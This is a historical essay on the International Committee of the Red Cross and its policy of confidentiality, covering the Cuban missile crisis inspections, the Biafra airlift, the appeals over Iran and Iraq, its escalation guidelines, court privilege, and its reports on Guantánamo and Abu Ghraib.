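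The two governments also had to agree on whose ships would carry the inspectors. The Soviets offered Soviet or neutral ships. The Americans offered an unarmed troop transport, and later gave Rüegger a list of Swedish ships that the ICRC could charter. Moscow did prepare for the inspections. *Telegram (No.4448) from the Minister of the USSR Merchant Fleet* (Bakaev, 1962) ordered the captain of the *Amata* to move his crew into tighter quarters and make room for 16 Red Cross representatives. He was to wait off Havana, outside Cuban waters, follow the inspectors' instructions and have a motor boat ready to take them to arriving ships.

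According to the State Department's *Telegram 1684 from USUN, November 8*, the Soviets blamed the delay on the Americans for not accepting this ship. Yet Narasimhan had told the Soviets on 3 November that the United States had no objection to Soviet ships. The two sides also disagreed about who should pay. The Americans suggested charging the UN or splitting the cost equally. The Soviets would pay only for their own ships, since in their view the quarantine was illegal and the Americans were the ones demanding inspections.

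The most important dispute was over how long the inspections would last. Narasimhan had spoken of three to four weeks, but the captain of the *Amata* was to expect the inspectors to leave by 12 November. On 7 November, the Soviets told Rüegger that they would finish withdrawing the missiles on 10 November and saw no need for inspections after that. Rüegger said he needed "a good week" to get the inspectors working. The Americans wanted the inspections to continue until they lifted the quarantine, and would not say when that would be.

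### Why the inspections never began

By then the United States and the Soviet Union had found a way to check the withdrawal themselves. Soviet ships would carry the missiles home uncovered on deck, and American ships would come alongside to count and photograph them. The US Navy made the first such check on 7 November, the day after Rüegger began his talks. According to a Soviet record published by the Wilson Center, U Thant asked privately whether the ICRC might monitor the outgoing missiles too, but it never did.

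On 9 November, Rüegger told the Americans that he saw little use in going ahead. Stevenson agreed in *Telegram 1703 from USUN, November 9*, because the quarantine already allowed as much inspection of incoming ships as the United States thought necessary. Rüegger flew home the next day. The Americans lifted the quarantine later that month.

Fischer attributes the failure to Castro's refusal, which complicated and delayed any arrangement, and to the Soviet deadline. The direct US-Soviet deal seems at least as important. Once the US Navy could see the missiles leaving and American planes could keep photographing Cuba, neither side needed the ICRC enough to compromise on the dates. Such a deal was possible because the missiles were on open decks, where a passing ship could easily count them. Weapons hidden under other cargo would have been much harder to check.

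The ICRC also lost what chance it had of inspecting the ships because it was unprepared. The Soviets accepted it as inspector on 29 October, twelve days before they expected to finish the withdrawal. A trained team could have started within that time, although the quarrel over searches might still have delayed it. Modern arms inspectorates keep such teams, but the ICRC had none. On 8 November Rüegger was still asking Geneva to name a leader for the Swiss team. The Wilson Center's *Note for the Division of International Organizations regarding ICRC Involvement* (1962), a Swiss foreign ministry document of 20 November, mentions numerous Swiss who had volunteered for the inspection. The head of the federal police wanted to screen any candidates before the ICRC appointed them.

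It was also unclear whether Swiss volunteers could have done what the Americans wanted. The ICRC's delegates had experience of assessing camps, but not of recognising missile parts in a ship's hold. The two nuclear rivals agreed on the ICRC as inspector within a day because of its reputation, but that reputation would not have helped inspectors tell whether a ship was carrying weapons.

### Whether arms inspection was the ICRC's business

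The ICRC's members had disagreed about the request from the start. According to Maurer, Boissier held their meeting in secret at a private club in Geneva's old town. Some members feared that such a political task would compromise the ICRC's neutrality and therefore its ability to help victims of war. Others thought the ICRC could not morally refuse when there was a risk of nuclear war.

Boissier appealed to the principle of humanity. The Red Cross movement had adopted a new statement of its principles in 1961, in which humanity includes preventing suffering as well as relieving it, and promoting "lasting peace amongst all peoples". Fischer thinks the ICRC could not have made its offer without this text.

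The wording gave the ICRC little basis for searching ships, because it sets a goal without giving the ICRC any task. The Soviet delegation had proposed in 1961 to make the promotion of peace a separate principle, but the movement rejected this for fear of political controversy (Palmieri, 2024, *Si vis pacem, impera bellum*). Palmieri, the ICRC's own historian, writes that the ICRC made its offer in 1962 without "any agreed mandate".

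Maurer says another argument decided the matter. Professor Schindler, an expert on international law, said the ICRC could not do its humanitarian work after a nuclear war. He drew on the experience of Marcel Junod, an ICRC delegate who had been in Hiroshima in 1945. If Schindler was right, letting a nuclear war happen to protect the ICRC's neutrality would have made no sense.

A refusal by the ICRC might not have made war more likely, which weakens Schindler's argument. Kennedy and Khrushchev had already reached their agreement when the ICRC's members met, and U Thant's list included other inspectors. Bretscher wanted neutral states to inspect the ships. But the members could not know that the agreement would hold, and finding another inspector whom both sides accepted would have taken time.

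The Swiss government was uneasy, as it had been in 1942. Dodis' *Procès-verbal interne de la 73e séance du 9 novembre 1962* (1962), the minutes of a cabinet meeting, records that one minister, Bonvin, thought the ICRC's statutes forbade the task and worried that it would occupy the organisation just when it needed to be free for its normal work. The foreign minister, Wahlen, doubted that inspectors would find every weapon. He reminded his colleagues that they could only advise the ICRC, and they agreed to contact Boissier again.

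These minutes also qualify Maurer's statement that the ICRC decided to accept the UN's request. On 9 November the cabinet heard that the ICRC was still hesitating, had sent Rüegger only to gather information, and would decide after his return. The crisis ended before the ICRC had to decide.

The ICRC's *Annual Report of the International Committee* (1963) conceded that the mission was outside its traditional humanitarian work but took the request as proof of confidence in the organization. The rest of the movement approved, and a Red Cross conference in Vienna in 1965 encouraged the ICRC to help prevent conflicts, in contact with the UN and with the agreement of the states concerned. The president of the French Red Cross, André François-Poncet, wanted to go much further, with a fifth Geneva Convention that would put the ICRC in charge of monitoring a nuclear test ban.

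The ICRC's leaders chose a narrower rule. They would offer such help again only if there was a danger of nuclear war, the UN declared itself unable to act, the mission would be effective and in keeping with Red Cross principles, and all the parties accepted the ICRC's terms. The Cuban mission would probably not have met these conditions. The UN was organising the inspections itself, and Gonard, who briefed the Swiss president on the ICRC's discussions, doubted the inspections would work.

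## 1967–2005: Biafra, the Iran–Iraq War and the written rules on speaking out

In 1962 the ICRC insisted on Cuba's consent before it would help to search ships on the high seas, but in 1968 it flew food into Nigeria at night without the Nigerian government's consent.

On 30 May 1967, after massacres of Igbo people in other parts of Nigeria, the largely Igbo south-east declared independence as the Republic of Biafra. The federal government blockaded the region and attacked it later that year. Hunger killed an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 people before Biafra surrendered in January 1970, according to a University of Geneva magazine article on the work of the historian Marie-Luce Desgrandchamps.

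### The airlift to Biafra

The ICRC was badly prepared for a famine. Its headquarters had 149 employees at the start of 1967, fewer than half as many as in 1949. The committee's 17 members met once a month and had an average age of 65. They relied on Swiss diplomats in Lagos, then the Nigerian capital, where most people expected a quick federal victory.

*'Organising the unpredictable'* (Desgrandchamps, 2012) explains that both sides treated relief as a question of sovereignty. Nigeria accepted aid for Biafra in principle but wanted to control what went in and by which route. Biafra's leaders set their own conditions to show that they did not take orders from Lagos. In late spring 1968 the ICRC made a public appeal, "SOS Biafra", for an end to the blockade. It had not told the Nigerian government beforehand, and relations got worse.

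In early August, 600 tonnes of food were waiting in Lagos, while only 30 tonnes had reached Calabar, a port about 100 kilometres from the rebel lines. Missionary organisations were already flying supplies into Biafra secretly at night. The ICRC decided to do the same, and from September it ran a regular airlift from the island of Fernando Po. It also distributed food in areas that the federal army had retaken, to avoid helping only one side. By the end of the war it had flown 20,000 tons of relief to Biafra and sent about 80,000 tons to the federal side, according to Desgrandchamps's *Biafra*. The churches' airlift carried another 61,000 tons to Biafra.

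Auguste Lindt, the Swiss ambassador in Moscow, ran the operation. The Swiss government had lent him to the ICRC on condition that the committee did not interfere with him. When Equatorial Guinea obstructed the flights at the end of 1968, he tried to move them to Libreville in Gabon. The committee overruled him because Gabon had recognised Biafra and arms for the rebels passed through Libreville. He moved part of the airlift to Dahomey (now Benin) instead.

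Nigeria ended the arrangement the next summer. On 28 May 1969 the authorities arrested Lindt when he landed in Lagos and declared him persona non grata. On the night of 5–6 June, the Nigerian air force shot down a DC-7 that the Swedish Red Cross had lent to the ICRC. *Ceremony of Tribute* (1969), a notice in the ICRC's journal, names the four crew members who died on the way to the Biafran airstrip at Uli. The ICRC suspended the airlift on 11 June and never resumed it. On 30 June, Nigeria removed the ICRC as coordinator of relief on the federal side.

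The airlift had lasted nine months for reasons that had little to do with trust. According to Desgrandchamps, Nigeria put up with the flights because its air defences were weak and because public opinion in Britain, its main Western backer, threatened British support. Many Nigerians saw the flights as Western interference that kept the rebellion alive. This view had some basis, because the relief operation brought in money that Biafra's leaders could spend on weapons, among other things. Pérouse de Montclos, in *Humanitarian Aid and the Biafra War*, argues that relief helped them fight on for more than a year.

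People at the ICRC thought they had done Nigeria a great service, and blamed the quarrel on what they saw as Africans' inability to understand neutrality. Yet they had kept the Nigerian Red Cross out of most decisions and filled the senior posts with Swiss recruits, some of whom knew little about the country. The ICRC sent four times as much food to the federal side as to Biafra, but it still did not look neutral in Lagos, because food has military value to a besieged army whatever the intentions of the people who deliver it.

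### The French doctors

The French Red Cross sent medical teams to work for the ICRC in Biafra from September 1968. *MSF's The founding* describes a team of six, including the doctors Max Récamier and Bernard Kouchner. The ICRC barred its staff from speaking publicly about what they saw. In November, Récamier and Kouchner spoke out anyway in the newspaper *Le Monde*, and Kouchner set up a committee against what he called genocide in Biafra. In December 1971 he and others founded Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders.

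The young doctors argued for bearing witness because medicine could not remove the cause of the suffering. Kouchner recalled in the *Inquirer's Doctors Without Borders* that children were dying in huge numbers because the army was blocking supplies, and that to the doctors "speaking out against this situation was our duty as medics". He also invoked the ICRC's silence on the Holocaust and, as Farré records, later called its explanations for that silence shameful. If the blockade of Biafra was another genocide, a doctor who treated its victims and kept quiet was repeating the ICRC's mistake.

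The ICRC reacted to the *Le Monde* article more warmly than the later story suggests. According to the University of Geneva article, it praised the piece internally and reprinted part of it in its journal. An information specialist the ICRC sent to Biafra interviewed Kouchner. The organisation also sent many official complaints to the two sides, the UN and the Organisation of African Unity, so it was not entirely silent. It kept working with the French Red Cross until the end of the war. Its answer in principle, which it later put in its written rules, was that confidentiality lets delegates reach more victims, in the present war and in future ones.

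Historians now doubt much of the founding story. Desgrandchamps writes that the French doctors' revolt against the ICRC "has been greatly overstated", and that their testimony was part of the French government's strategy to support Biafra. The government chose journalists to send there, and the foreign ministry directed the French Red Cross's operations. Biafra's leaders also hired Markpress, a public relations agency in Geneva, to help convince the world that Nigeria was committing genocide.

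Rony Brauman, who was president of MSF from 1982 to 1994, goes further. He says the genocide never happened and the founders' break with the ICRC is a myth created afterwards. Kouchner calls this revisionism. Maillard (2008), in *1968-2008 : le Biafra ou le sens de l’humanitaire*, has some sympathy with Kouchner. He thinks Brauman's preferred explanations for the rise of MSF, such as ambulance services, cheaper travel and television, do not explain why so many doctors and members of the public identified with the Biafra story. But he also notes that Kouchner's writings of 1968 and 1969 were fairly lenient toward the Red Cross.

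Davey's *Humanitarian action beyond the French doctors* finds that MSF developed the practice of public witness gradually, as it grew and gained experience. Brauman joked in 2021 that the founders thought they had invented humanitarian witness, but had invented humanitarian medicine almost without knowing it. The remark was reprinted in *Le Quotidien du Médecin's La citation de la semaine par Rony Brauman*.

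The doctors were right that people were starving behind a blockade, which they could see for themselves. They could not tell from a hospital in Biafra whether the government in Lagos meant to exterminate the Igbo, and the Biafrans who made that claim needed foreign support. Biafra's leaders were also partly to blame for the hunger, because they refused terms for relief. These are good reasons to check a charge of genocide before making it, but much weaker reasons to say nothing about a blockade.

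### The appeals over Iran and Iraq

In 1981 the ICRC published guidelines on how it would respond to violations of the law of war, including when it would speak publicly. It soon had to use them in the war between Iraq and Iran, which had begun in September 1980. Both countries were bound by the Geneva Conventions, so delegates had a legal right to visit the prisoners on both sides.

The ICRC's annual reports show how much it tried in private before speaking out. In 1982 it recalled its heads of delegation to Geneva three times for consultations, and its president wrote to the Iranian authorities about the slow registration of prisoners. Delegates had serious difficulties during visits to Iranian camps in late July, and half the delegation returned to Geneva in early August. In October the ICRC's director of operations met Iran's president, Ali Khamenei, and Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein.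 Both governments assured him they would respect the Conventions.

Seven months later the ICRC gave up on discretion. In *ICRC's The Memorandum of May 7, 1983* (1983), it asked every state party to the Conventions to press Iran and Iraq to obey them. It based the request on Article 1, under which states promise both to respect the Conventions and to "ensure respect" for them. On 11 May it announced the appeal in a press release, reprinted in *MERIP's Excerpts from International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) press release* (1984).

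Iran said it held 45,000 to 50,000 Iraqi prisoners. The ICRC had registered only 30,000 of them, which left 15,000 to 20,000 families without news. It had last made a complete visit to an Iranian camp, with private interviews, in May 1982. The ICRC accused Iran of hiding senior officers and foreign volunteers, and of forcing prisoners to take part in demonstrations against their own government. It was also certain that prisoners had died or been injured in violent incidents at some camps.

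Delegates had much better access in Iraq, where they visited about 6,800 Iranian prisoners every month and spoke to them in private. But the ICRC had the names of several hundred others whom Iraq had hidden from it. The ICRC also reported frequent ill-treatment and at least three disturbances that guards had put down brutally, killing two prisoners. Iraq had also deported tens of thousands of Iranian civilians and systematically bombed towns. Soldiers on both sides had executed captives and killed or abandoned enemy wounded.

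Nine months later, in a second memorandum dated 10 February 1984, the ICRC told the same governments that its first appeal had achieved very little. Its work for prisoners in Iran had stopped again on 27 July 1983. Some death certificates Iran had sent for Iraqis "killed in action" named men whom delegates had visited in Iranian camps. The ICRC also disclosed its own condition for resuming work, which was that Iran stop the political "re-education" of prisoners.

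Iraq had done more. Random brutality by guards had decreased, discipline had improved since the autumn, and delegates had been able to register several dozen of the hidden prisoners. In January 1984, Iraq released 190 prisoners for repatriation, 87 of them badly wounded or sick, but it went on bombing Iranian towns.

Iran let the delegates back in on 19 May 1984. By October they had seen about 29,000 prisoners in nine camps, although the Iranians moved some men away before the delegates arrived. On 10 October, delegates witnessed an incident at the Gorgan camp in which prisoners died. The ICRC reported it to both governments and reminded Iran of its duty to investigate. Iran suspended all the ICRC's work and accused it of spying for Iraq and provoking violence in the camps. Visits did not resume until 1986, according to the ICRC's summary of its work in the war.

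Iran and Iraq both used the ICRC's words against each other, as the belligerents had done in the First World War. Iran had the Gorgan report circulated at the United Nations on 7 November. On 23 November the ICRC's president, Alexander Hay, told ambassadors in Geneva that Iranian policy forced prisoners "to choose between treason or death". Four days later Iraq sent Hay's speech to the UN as proof that its complaints were justified (Al-Qaysi, 1984, *Letter dated 27 November 1984 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*). The UN, not the ICRC, sent a mission of inquiry, which found that neither country treated its prisoners as badly as the enemy alleged or as well as it claimed, according to *Prisoners of war in Iran and Iraq*.

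It is hard to tell what the appeals achieved. Hay credited the ICRC's return to the Iranian camps in 1984 to pressure from other governments and the ICRC's own patience. Iran had stopped the visits less than three months after the first appeal, but it had been obstructing them for more than a year before that. In Iraq, the improvements came after the appeal, but also after many private complaints about the same problems.

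The Iraqi case shows that a government can be publicly condemned and still let delegates in. Reciprocity may explain why. Iraq had about seven times as many men in enemy hands as Iran did, so it had more to gain from visits and letters. Iran had less to gain, and private interviews threatened its attempts to turn Iraqi prisoners against their own government.

### Four steps from private talks to condemnation

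The ICRC revised its guidelines in 2005 and published them as *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross in the event of violations*. They set out escalating responses, from a private complaint to public condemnation. Whenever the ICRC goes beyond a private complaint, it tries to return to private talks as soon as it can.

The ICRC starts with *confidential representations*. Delegates take the problem to the people directly responsible for it, or to their superiors, and ask them to put it right. If this fails, the ICRC can turn to *humanitarian mobilisation*, discreetly asking others to help, such as a government close to the offender, a regional organisation or an influential individual. It can give them confidential information if this is strictly necessary and it has every reason to believe they will keep it secret. It does not tell other states what measures to take.

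The next step is a *public declaration on the quality of the dialogue*, in which the ICRC announces that a government is not responding properly to its recommendations. The ICRC can mention the problem in general terms, but it does not describe the consequences in detail, call anything illegal or reveal the recommendations. The declaration is meant to pressure the government and to stop people from taking the ICRC's silence as a sign that all is well.

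The last step is *public condemnation*, a statement that acts attributable to a named party violate the law of war. All four of these conditions must hold:

1. The violations are major, and the party has repeated them or is likely to.
2. Delegates have seen the violations themselves, or reliable and verifiable sources have established that they took place and on what scale.
3. Confidential representations have failed to end the violations, and so has humanitarian mobilisation if the ICRC has tried it.
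4. Publicity is in the interest of the people affected or threatened.

The 1981 version, whose conditions are listed in a note in *The International Committee of the Red Cross and the implementation* (1994), was slightly stricter because violations had to have been repeated already. Since 2005 the ICRC has been able to condemn a first massacre if it expects another. Both versions allow it to rely on outside sources, so a government can no longer prevent a condemnation just by keeping delegates away from the evidence.

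Confidentiality therefore depends on the authorities' commitment to take account of the ICRC's recommendations, and the ICRC reserves the right to go beyond confidential talks if they do not. But the ICRC alone decides when talks have failed. The guidelines set no deadline, and even when all four conditions hold, the ICRC may condemn but does not have to. A government could probably keep the ICRC quiet for years by making small improvements from time to time.

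The guidelines also bar the ICRC from acting as a commission of inquiry. If all the parties ask, it may help to set one up by suggesting qualified people from outside the organization, provided this does not endanger its other work or its reputation for neutrality. It had followed essentially the same rule over the graves at Katyn. So the ICRC may publicly accuse a government based on its own information, but it will not conduct a formal investigation that could test the accusation.

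### The conditions applied to October 1942

When the committee decided not to issue an appeal during the Holocaust, neither the guidelines nor much of the law behind them existed. Applying them to that decision is still a useful test, because they are partly meant for cases where a private body has alarming but incomplete information.

The condition of **major and repeated violations** was clearly met. Germany was deporting civilians from several countries and shooting hostages, and reports of mass shootings of Jews had been reaching Geneva for more than a year. Gaps in the treaties in force in 1942 would not have mattered, because the 2005 guidelines also cover breaches of "other fundamental rules" where the law of war does not formally apply.

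Whether the ICRC had **reliable and verifiable sources** depends on the accusation. Farré notes that the ICRC's own delegation in Berlin had reported the deportation of Jews from the city to the east. The ICRC could therefore have condemned the deportations with confidence. It also had several independent reports of mass shootings, which probably met the standard too. A plan to kill every Jew in Europe was harder to establish, because the evidence was second-hand and nobody in Geneva could verify the scale.

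**Failure of private steps.** The German Red Cross had refused to answer questions about Jewish detainees, and the ICRC's note of 24 September had produced nothing. But the note was only three weeks old, and nobody senior had gone to Berlin. On a strict reading, the condition that private steps had failed was not met, because the ICRC had not tried hard enough. That would be perverse, since an organisation could then use its own timidity to justify its silence. The ICRC's explanation of the rule allows an exception where the violations are clearly deliberate policy or the authorities are inaccessible, and both were true of Germany in 1942.

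**The interest of the people affected** is the least clear of the four. The people affected by the deportations were mainly Jews, who had very little to lose from publicity and might have gained from a warning. The members also feared losing access to prisoners of war, who were not victims of the violations in question. The guidelines do not specify whether the ICRC may weigh one group's lives against another's access to parcels and visits. They do require it to consider long-term interests, and give it a greater responsibility when it witnesses serious events that the public does not know about.

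On balance, the conditions would have allowed the ICRC to condemn the deportations and shootings in October 1942, but perhaps not to announce a plan of extermination. They would not have required it to do either.

The ICRC could more easily have justified a declaration on the quality of the dialogue, announcing that Germany was no longer answering its questions about certain deported civilians. The German Red Cross had confirmed this in writing, so the ICRC would not have needed to prove what had happened to the deportees. Nobody knows whether such a statement would have saved lives, but the world would have learned that the usual channel had closed.

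### Whether confidential persuasion works

The ICRC defines persuasion as convincing someone, in confidential dialogue, to do something that is their responsibility. It has no doubt that this often succeeds, and its annual reports contain some examples. In 1981, according to the ICRC, Israel was gradually changing conditions for security detainees in the occupied territories in line with its recommendations. In June, Israel gave them the same food as prisoners held in Israel, and in July it increased family visits from one to two a month. The delegates had been bringing up prison conditions with Israel since 1967, and overcrowding was still their main concern.

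This is evidence because the changes were specific and matched what the delegates had asked for. But the account is the ICRC's own, and Israel may have had other reasons to make the changes. The improvements in the Iraqi camps raise the same doubts, and are harder to interpret because the ICRC had complained both privately and publicly. In Iran, private persuasion alone had failed for more than a year.

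These cases suggest that persuasion works best on food, visits and discipline, when a government has already decided to let delegates in. They offer little reason to think persuasion can change policies a government cares about, such as Iran's re-education of prisoners or Iraq's bombing of towns.

Existing research does not settle how often persuasion succeeds. The legal scholar Steven Ratner's *Law Promotion Beyond Law Talk* (2011) found that the ICRC often leaves the law out of the conversation when it thinks another argument will work better. Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, defended its approach in *Speaking Out or Remaining Silent in Humanitarian Work* (2004). David Forsythe's history *The Humanitarians* (2005) is more concerned with the organisation itself. In a passage that Desgrandchamps quotes, Forsythe says the ICRC has changed only slowly, often when the likely consequences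 "left little choice", which suggests that the ICRC itself has needed more than gentle persuasion to change.

Outsiders can hardly measure success any better while the evidence is secret, because they would need to know what delegates found in each prison, what they recommended and what the authorities then did. When the ICRC (2012) set out its confidentiality policy, its general files stayed closed for 40 years and files with personal information for 60. In a later communication policy, the ICRC argues that confidentiality is compatible with transparency if it publishes what is not confidential and explains why it withholds the rest. That may reassure donors, but researchers still would not have the reports they need.

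Even with open archives, comparing the effects of private persuasion and public condemnation would be difficult. Under its own rules, the ICRC condemns a government only after private talks have failed. If conditions improve less often after a condemnation than after a private complaint, this may only mean that the condemned governments were more stubborn to begin with.

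## 1999–2013: secrecy in court, at Guantánamo and at Abu Ghraib

The ICRC's confidential reports normally stay closed for decades. But between 2004 and 2009, the American press published parts of several reports on prisoners held by the United States, so outsiders could compare what delegates had told the US government with what it did. A few years earlier, an international court had ruled that the ICRC had a legal right to secrecy.

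### The interpreter who wanted to testify

In 1999 the UN's war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was preparing to try Blagoje Simić and other Bosnian Serbs for crimes against their non-Serb neighbours around the town of Bosanski Šamac. A former ICRC interpreter contacted the prosecutors and offered to testify, although he, like all ICRC staff, had signed a pledge of discretion. He had gone with delegates to places of detention and to an exchange of civilians, and the prosecutors thought he could help prove some of the accused guilty.

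The ICRC objected that governments and armed groups would shut its delegates out if they thought anyone on the team might later testify. It admitted that nobody could fully verify this prediction, because it did not let its staff testify. It supported its argument with an affidavit from a senior ICRC official, letters from nine prominent people, and an affidavit from the British general Sir Rupert Smith. Smith said that the Bosnian Serbs had agreed to the evacuation of civilians from the enclave of Žepa in 1995 because they saw the ICRC as independent, and that the civilians would probably not have survived otherwise.

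The prosecutors replied that the harm was unproven and that the court could hide the fact that an ICRC employee had testified. They wanted the judges to weigh the ICRC's interest against the value of the evidence in each case.

On 27 July 1999 the judges refused to hear the interpreter. The majority ruling, ICTY (1999), reasoned from the tasks that the Geneva Conventions give the ICRC, such as visiting prisoners. The majority held that states that ratified the Conventions must have meant the ICRC to have the means to do this work, and accepted that confidentiality was one of those means. The states therefore had a duty to keep the ICRC's information out of court. The judges found the same rule in customary law, because 188 states had ratified the Conventions and several had promised not to call ICRC staff as witnesses. They held that the rule did not allow them to weigh confidentiality against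 the importance of the evidence.

The judges said they could not exhaustively assess whether testimony would make the ICRC lose access, and they relied mainly on the ICRC's own affidavits. So the ruling establishes a right to confidentiality but adds little independent evidence that confidentiality gets delegates into camps.

One of the three judges, David Hunt, agreed to exclude the interpreter but was not persuaded that the protection was absolute. Hunt (1999), in *Separate Opinion of Judge David Hunt on Prosecutors Motion for a Ruling*, pointed out that the states' promises concerned their own national courts. He also said a court might need the last word if a delegate's evidence was vital to prove an accused person's innocence, or to convict someone in a trial of exceptional importance. In the first case, an absolute rule could send an innocent person to prison, and only the ICRC, whose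 own interests were at stake, could prevent it.

Hunt would have weighed the two interests, and he expected the ICRC to win almost every time. He thought it won here because the interpreter's evidence was not essential to the prosecution's case. But the prosecutors had given the judges only a brief description of that evidence, so the judges did not know exactly what they were excluding.

According to ICTY records, a defendant, Stevan Todorović, also asked for ICRC documents and witnesses that September. The tribunal refused the following year, and he later pleaded guilty.

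The best argument for an absolute rule is that it lets a delegate promise a prison commander in advance that the information will be kept out of court. Under Hunt's approach, the delegate could say only that a court would probably exclude it. The tribunal did not settle whether that difference would lead many commanders to refuse delegates access to their prisons.

### Rule 73

States were already negotiating a similar rule for the new International Criminal Court, a permanent court for war crimes and other grave crimes. Jeannet (2001), who had led the ICRC's work on the issue, recalls in *Non-Disclosure Of Evidence Before International Criminal Tribunals* that some diplomats had doubts. He thought the Simić ruling would have helped to convince them, but the tribunal kept it secret until October 1999.

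The resulting Rule 73 protects any information, documents or testimony the ICRC acquired through its work. The court can use such evidence only if the ICRC waives the protection, does not object in writing after consultations, or has already made the material public. The court can also use the same evidence from someone who obtained it independently of the ICRC. If the judges think ICRC evidence is very important to a case, they must consult the organisation and consider, among other things, the interests of justice and of the victims. The ICRC can still refuse, so the court must discuss the interests that worried Hunt but cannot decide between them.

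The ICRC says that no other organisation received this privilege. It also holds that a leak does not make a confidential report admissible as evidence.

### The terms of a visit

Delegates ask for the same basic terms in every country, which the ICRC (2004) listed in its report on Iraq to the occupying forces. Delegates must have access to all the prisoners within the ICRC's mandate, where they are held, and must be able to tour the premises. Otherwise the captor could show them only a prepared section, as the SS did at Theresienstadt.

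They also choose which prisoners to talk to, and they talk to them in private with no time limit. One man held near Baghdad airport told them that his interrogators beat him more when he said he would complain to the ICRC.

Delegates register prisoners' names, and the captor must notify them of arrests, transfers and releases. If a registered prisoner is missing at the next visit, the captor has to explain why. Delegates must also be able to return, because only a repeat visit can show whether the authorities kept their promises or punished anyone for talking.

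### Guantánamo

The United States began holding terrorism suspects at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, in January 2002, and ICRC delegates arrived that month. The Taliban and al-Qaeda held hardly any Americans, so reciprocity does not explain this access well. The ICRC's confidentiality may have helped, and so may the US wish to look law-abiding to allies. But a 2003 army manual, which WikiLeaks later published, put some prisoners off limits to the ICRC.

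In a confidential report in January 2003, the ICRC asked whether the treatment of prisoners at Guantánamo amounted to "psychological torture", according to UC Davis' *ICRC*, a collection of published extracts. In May the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, asked officials in Washington to introduce due legal process and make other significant changes for the more than 600 prisoners.

That October the ICRC complained publicly. The US State Department's *Excerpts from ICRC Press Statements on USG Detention Policies* records that Christophe Girod, the head of the ICRC's Washington delegation, called the open-ended detention unacceptable and said he was speaking out because of a lack of action. A colleague called Guantánamo "a legal black hole". The prisoners' mental health was getting worse, and CBS News counted 32 suicide attempts by 27 men.

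The complaint concerned the prisoners' legal position and its effect on their minds, but did not mention the ICRC's question about psychological torture. Under the ICRC's later guidelines, it was closer to a declaration on the quality of the dialogue than to a public condemnation. The ICRC (2003) kept its detailed findings private, sending them on 23 December to Major General Geoffrey Miller, the commander at Guantánamo, with copies to the Pentagon and the National Security Council, among others.

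In January 2004 American officials assured Kellenberger that they would review cases faster. A larger change came that June, when the Supreme Court ruled that the prisoners could challenge their detention in American courts. The Pentagon then set up tribunals to review each man's status. The ruling and the tribunals both followed the ICRC's complaint, but lawyers had started the court case in 2002, so the complaint was probably not the main cause.

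There is less sign of improvement in how interrogators treated the prisoners. Delegates who visited in June 2004 found a system devised to break the prisoners' will. *The New York Times* revealed this finding on 30 November.

### Five warnings about Iraq

After the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, delegates made about 29 visits to 14 places of detention run by the American-led coalition. They passed on what they found throughout the year:

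| Date | Who received it | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2003 | Political adviser to the British commander, in Qatar | Interrogation methods at the Umm Qasr camp | Systematic hooding and use of plastic handcuffs stopped at once in the interrogation section |
| May 2003 | US Central Command | More than 200 allegations of ill-treatment | Foreign prisoners no longer had to wear wristbands marked "terrorist" |
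| Early July 2003 | Coalition forces | About 50 allegations from the military intelligence section of Camp Cropper, near Baghdad airport | The section closed, and this ill-treatment declined sharply or stopped |
| November 2003 | The military police brigade guarding Abu Ghraib prison | Abuse that delegates had seen in October | A letter defending the treatment of "security detainees" |
| February 2004 | Paul Bremer, the American administrator, and General Ricardo Sanchez | A summary of the year's findings | Senior generals changed how they handled ICRC reports, but only after the leak in May |

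The first three responses come from the ICRC's own account, and the July report may not have caused the change that followed it. General John Abizaid, who ran Central Command, testified that his headquarters never received that report, though local officers may still have acted on it. If the ICRC's account is right, private warnings sometimes worked within days or weeks, even against methods interrogators were using to get information.

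They did not work at Abu Ghraib. In mid-October, delegates found prisoners in the isolation section naked in empty, completely dark concrete cells. They broke off the visit and demanded an explanation. The intelligence officer in charge told them this was "part of the process", in which prisoners earned clothes, bedding and light by cooperating. Other intelligence officers had told the ICRC that between 70 and 90 per cent of detainees in Iraq had been arrested by mistake.

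The army replied by letter on 24 December. It argued that prisoners who posed a security risk were not entitled to the full protection of the Geneva Conventions, according to *U.S. Disputed Protected Status Of Iraq Inmates* (Jehl and Lewis, 2004). It promised better clothing and water but left many of the specific complaints unanswered. It also asked delegates to make appointments before future visits, which would have ended surprise inspections of the worst cellblock. Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, the brigade commander, signed the letter but told UPI that army lawyers had drafted most of it (*Red Cross Iraq visits hampered*, 2004).

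The army did not open a criminal investigation until January 2004, after a soldier came forward with photographs. ICRC delegates had already described some of the same abuses, including prisoners paraded naked or with women's underwear on their heads, but their written report had not prompted a criminal investigation.

The public first saw the photographs in late April, and *The Wall Street Journal* published long extracts from the ICRC's February report on 7 May. By then the worst abuse at Abu Ghraib had probably ended. In *Army Report on Iraqi Prison Torture*, Major General George Fay of the US Army dated the abuses he linked to intelligence personnel between 25 July 2003 and 6 February 2004. This suggests that the photographs had an effect inside the army, through the criminal investigation, before anyone published them.

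Publication changed how the army handled the ICRC's reports. State Department officials had circulated the February report by 5 March, according to an email in Santos and Cassidy (2004), but Abizaid did not see it until May. He told senators that commanders at the lowest level sometimes received a report and worked on it confidentially. From then on, according to *All Red Cross Reports Now to Go Through Miller* (Rhem, 2004), General Miller, who had previously received the ICRC's findings on Guantánamo, would collect all the reports on Iraq and bring them to senior commanders.

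Abizaid's testimony suggests a weakness in the ICRC's theory of confidentiality, because secrecy in Iraq also allowed a report to go no further than the unit whose soldiers it concerned.

Kellenberger said that the leak had "profoundly disturbed" him. At a press conference, recorded in the ICRC's *Iraq* (2004), the director of operations, Pierre Krähenbühl, said that the coalition had dealt with some of the material problems and that the ICRC would have taken other measures if it had thought its visits made no difference. This defence is reasonable for Umm Qasr and Camp Cropper but much weaker for Abu Ghraib after the letter of 24 December. By then the ICRC had seen serious, repeated abuse for itself and had a written reply defending the system behind it. At least three of the ICRC's four conditions for public condemnation seem to have been met.

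### The CIA's prisoners

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA also held suspects in secret prisons abroad. It did not let the ICRC in, although the ICRC offered its usual confidentiality. The ICRC repeatedly asked the US government about the detainees in private, and in January 2004 it said publicly that it was worried about them.

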